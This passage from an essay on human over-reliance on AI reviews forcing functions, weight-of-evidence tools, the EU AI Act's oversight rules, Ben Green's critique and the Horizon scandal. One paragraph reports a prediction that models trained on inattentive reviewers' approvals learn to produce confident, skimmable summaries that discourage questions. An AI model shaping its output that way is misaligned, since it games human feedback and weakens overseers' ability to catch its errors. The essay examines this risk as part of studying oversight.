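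If people behaved the same way with a 95% accurate model, they would send about 284 of every 1,000 claims for more research, of which 32 would be wrong and 252 right. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a check, catching those 32 errors saves as much as 1,600 checks cost. The research would then be worth doing, even though most of the claims are right, as long as it finds the truth and costs less than about 5.6 times as much as a check for each claim.

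The experiment also shows that displays of confidence can mislead people. The researchers chose the eight claims so that high and low certainty came equally often with right and wrong verdicts, which made the percentage useless as a guide. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from a similar figure only because it was accurate.

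For people to check a machine's conclusions, the evidence has to be close at hand. In this experiment, 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, a language model's answers came with links, and people clicked on at least one of them only 22–28% of the time. They still over-relied on the model less than people whose answers had no links. But the researchers had vetted those sources, so even unopened links led to accurate information. If a model cites sources that don't support its answer, an unopened link could give false reassurance.

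### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca and colleagues borrowed another idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and enforced pauses, called *cognitive forcing functions*, to interrupt hasty judgements at the moment of decision. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no AI. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations at once, in some cases with a note when its confidence was low. The rest had one of three forcing designs. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image.

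The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for companies whose customers can switch to other software. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for the people most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

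All three designs take extra time. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases, and people who answer first have to do the whole job before the machine helps. But they also stay in practice, and their employer can use their first answers to calculate how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's.

Answering first only partly protects people from a machine's errors. The dermatology physicians all answered before they saw CORA's advice, and its errors still misled some of them. Answering first may be more useful for getting more ideas onto a list than for resisting a single wrong answer.

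### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend an answer and perhaps explain it. With what he calls *evaluative AI*, a person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the machine gives the evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending one. This resembles Chamberlin's method of considering several hypotheses at once. Miller concedes that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in very large numbers.

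One way to build such a tool is to calculate the *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis over its alternatives:

weight = log₂ [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose a doctor is checking a skin mark for melanoma. An irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other marks, so it is four times as common in melanomas and has a weight of +2. An even colour appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other marks, so its weight is −1. If the two features are independent, their weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of melanoma. The doctor can repeat this for each rival diagnosis to see which features support one and count against another.

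The evidence in this example favours melanoma, but melanoma may still be unlikely. If only one such mark in ten is a melanoma, evidence that doubles the odds raises the probability from 10% to 18%. Someone who sees only the evidence has to remember to account for the starting odds.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a tool based on weight of evidence. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation, but accuracy still rose overall. With a machine that is almost always right, the added under-reliance could outweigh the benefit.

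*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the approach to images and demonstrates it with a web application that lists evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer. The paper does not report a trial of the tool with doctors.

The panels of candidate answers that failed in Shi and colleagues' comparison look rather similar to evaluative AI, but they gave only an argument in favour of each candidate, so raters couldn't see what counted against Sonnet's preferred answer. Evaluative AI also shows the evidence against each hypothesis, which may be why it did better, though the tasks also differed. However, a program that misreads an image will still misstate the evidence for every hypothesis. It can also weigh only the hypotheses it is given, so the disordered compounds missing from the A-Lab's analysis would be missing here too.

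### A pause before relying on an answer

In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a routine for researchers who work with language models. They worry that a suggestion that was useful for exploring a problem gradually becomes a premise without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher puts a tentative idea into one prompt, the model elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as though it were established.

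Their remedy, published in November 2026, is to stop at four points: when choosing a hypothesis, when putting a method to the test, when turning a result into a claim, and when carrying the claim into a paper or proposal. The researcher should also stop whenever several conclusions rest on one unchecked assumption, or the work goes beyond their expertise. The initials of the five steps spell the name:

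1. Pin down the claim in one's own words.
2. Ask and challenge, by looking for an objection that could change the decision.
3. Uncover assumptions and alternatives, including any rival explanation that fits the facts equally well.
4. Scrutinise the evidence, using a source, test or observation outside the conversation with the AI.
5. Exercise judgement by accepting, revising, rejecting or deferring the claim, and write down why.

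They illustrate the routine with an invented example, in which a team's AI-designed robot controller makes fewer errors than an existing controller in a simulation. When the team pauses, it realises that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with that of the real sensors or tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one. The team puts off its claim until there is a fair comparison. The example shows how the routine should go, but it isn't evidence that researchers would notice these problems.

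Nobody has yet reported a test of the whole routine. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing it with unrestricted use of AI, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length, and counting how many planted false premises and unsupported citations people carry forward. The delay is a useful comparison because Buçinca's 30-second wait suggests that part of any benefit might come from waiting. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that the steps can become a formality, particularly if researchers ask the AI to justify its own proposal.

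The fourth step is the most useful because an outside check can expose an error that the researcher and the model share. The procedure's weakness is that the researcher has to decide to stop. Fixed stopping points help, but someone who thinks a claim is obviously right will be tempted to rush through all five steps.

### Does a rule requiring human review work?

Governments can require scrutiny. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

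Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself, since Skitka's participants followed most of their aid's wrong directives despite the warning. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two people to verify a match separately, with exceptions. If each person independently caught 40% of false matches, together they would catch 64%. Skitka's team found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone. Those crews worked side by side, however, so separate verification should do better.

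In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and blame the official when it goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit their case to public review.

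The evidence for Green's first claim is strong where reviewers have only the machine's output, or must predict something that people predict badly, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. It is weaker where reviewers have better information than the machine, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. Green's proposal would identify such cases because it would require agencies to show that their reviewers catch errors.

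*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the criticism to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The user has to approve the agent's actions, follow its plan and foresee the consequences while pursuing their own goal, and the agent works faster than anyone can read. People who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve.

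Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the systems worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the system learns to produce confident summaries that discourage questions. They predict this but present no case in which it has happened.

One position paper lists what reviewers need under six headings: friction at important moments, careful choice of which actions require approval, monitoring of how well review is working, training, a manageable workload, and a properly designed role. Some of these needs concern the job more than the software. A reviewer should have the expertise to judge the output, should not benefit from approving it, and should not have to meet targets that reward speed. The paper also suggests breaks and regular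 periods of work without AI. It draws its list from earlier research and does not test how the measures work together.

Their most practical suggestion for an organisation is to plant known errors in the machine's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This measures the catch rate directly, which an ordinary audit of outcomes can't do, but a precise estimate takes a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 50 has a catch rate of 60%, give or take 14 points. With only 10 planted errors, the margin is about 30 points.

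Planting errors might also keep people checking. If a 99% accurate machine produces 1,000 conclusions and the employer adds 50 false ones, nearly 6% of the cases a reviewer sees will be wrong instead of 1%. The drawbacks are the extra cases to review, the risk that a planted error gets used as if it were real, and workplace surveillance that managers could turn against staff.

### When the law presumes that the computer is right

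Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament then repealed the section, and courts have since presumed that computers were working properly unless there is evidence that they weren't. This saves trouble with most records, but it leaves the accused to raise doubts about a system they may know nothing about.

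Also in 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon. To challenge the figures, a defendant would have needed technical records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

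A court sees only the cases where something looks wrong, so the presumption can mislead it even though most computers work most of the time. If staff steal money in 20 of 10,000 branches and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in 50 others, the software is right about 99.5% of the branches. But only 20 of the 70 branches with a reported shortfall have a thief, so an accusation based on the shortfall alone would be wrong more than twice as often as right.

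The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021 and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Some defendants had pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by legislation in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption. Restoring the old rule would be cumbersome, because prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every phone and till receipt. A narrower duty to disclose known faults and error logs would give the defence records to check.

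### Which remedies keep the good advice?

Guo and colleagues distinguish between following a machine too often and following it in the wrong cases, which helps to sort these remedies. Warnings, delays and accountability mainly give people more reason to think. That helps if they could have spotted the error with a little effort, as Skitka's participants could by reading a gauge. If they can't tell good conclusions from bad ones, more doubt will only make them reject both more often. Accurate confidence figures, original records and evidence against a hypothesis help people tell the two apart, so these remedies are less likely to make people reject good advice.

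The best-supported remedy on this test is an accurate display of confidence for each case, though the evidence comes from 30 pilots and one kind of hazard. Incentives also pass the test, since payment with immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers and accept slightly more right ones, but few jobs reveal the right answer within seconds. Evaluative AI raised accuracy, though people also rejected slightly more good advice. Showing evidence beside the answer is promising but needs a trial with a control group that doesn't see it.

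Asking people to answer before they see the machine's conclusion is harder to justify for routine work with an accurate machine, because it uses up most of the time the machine would save. I would keep it for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the person is good at the task without help, and for trainees, who need the practice anyway. Explanations that only argue for the machine's answer don't make people check it.

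An organisation can find out what works for its own staff by planting errors in machine conclusions before and after a change and comparing how many the reviewers catch. It should also track how often reviewers reject conclusions that turn out to be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
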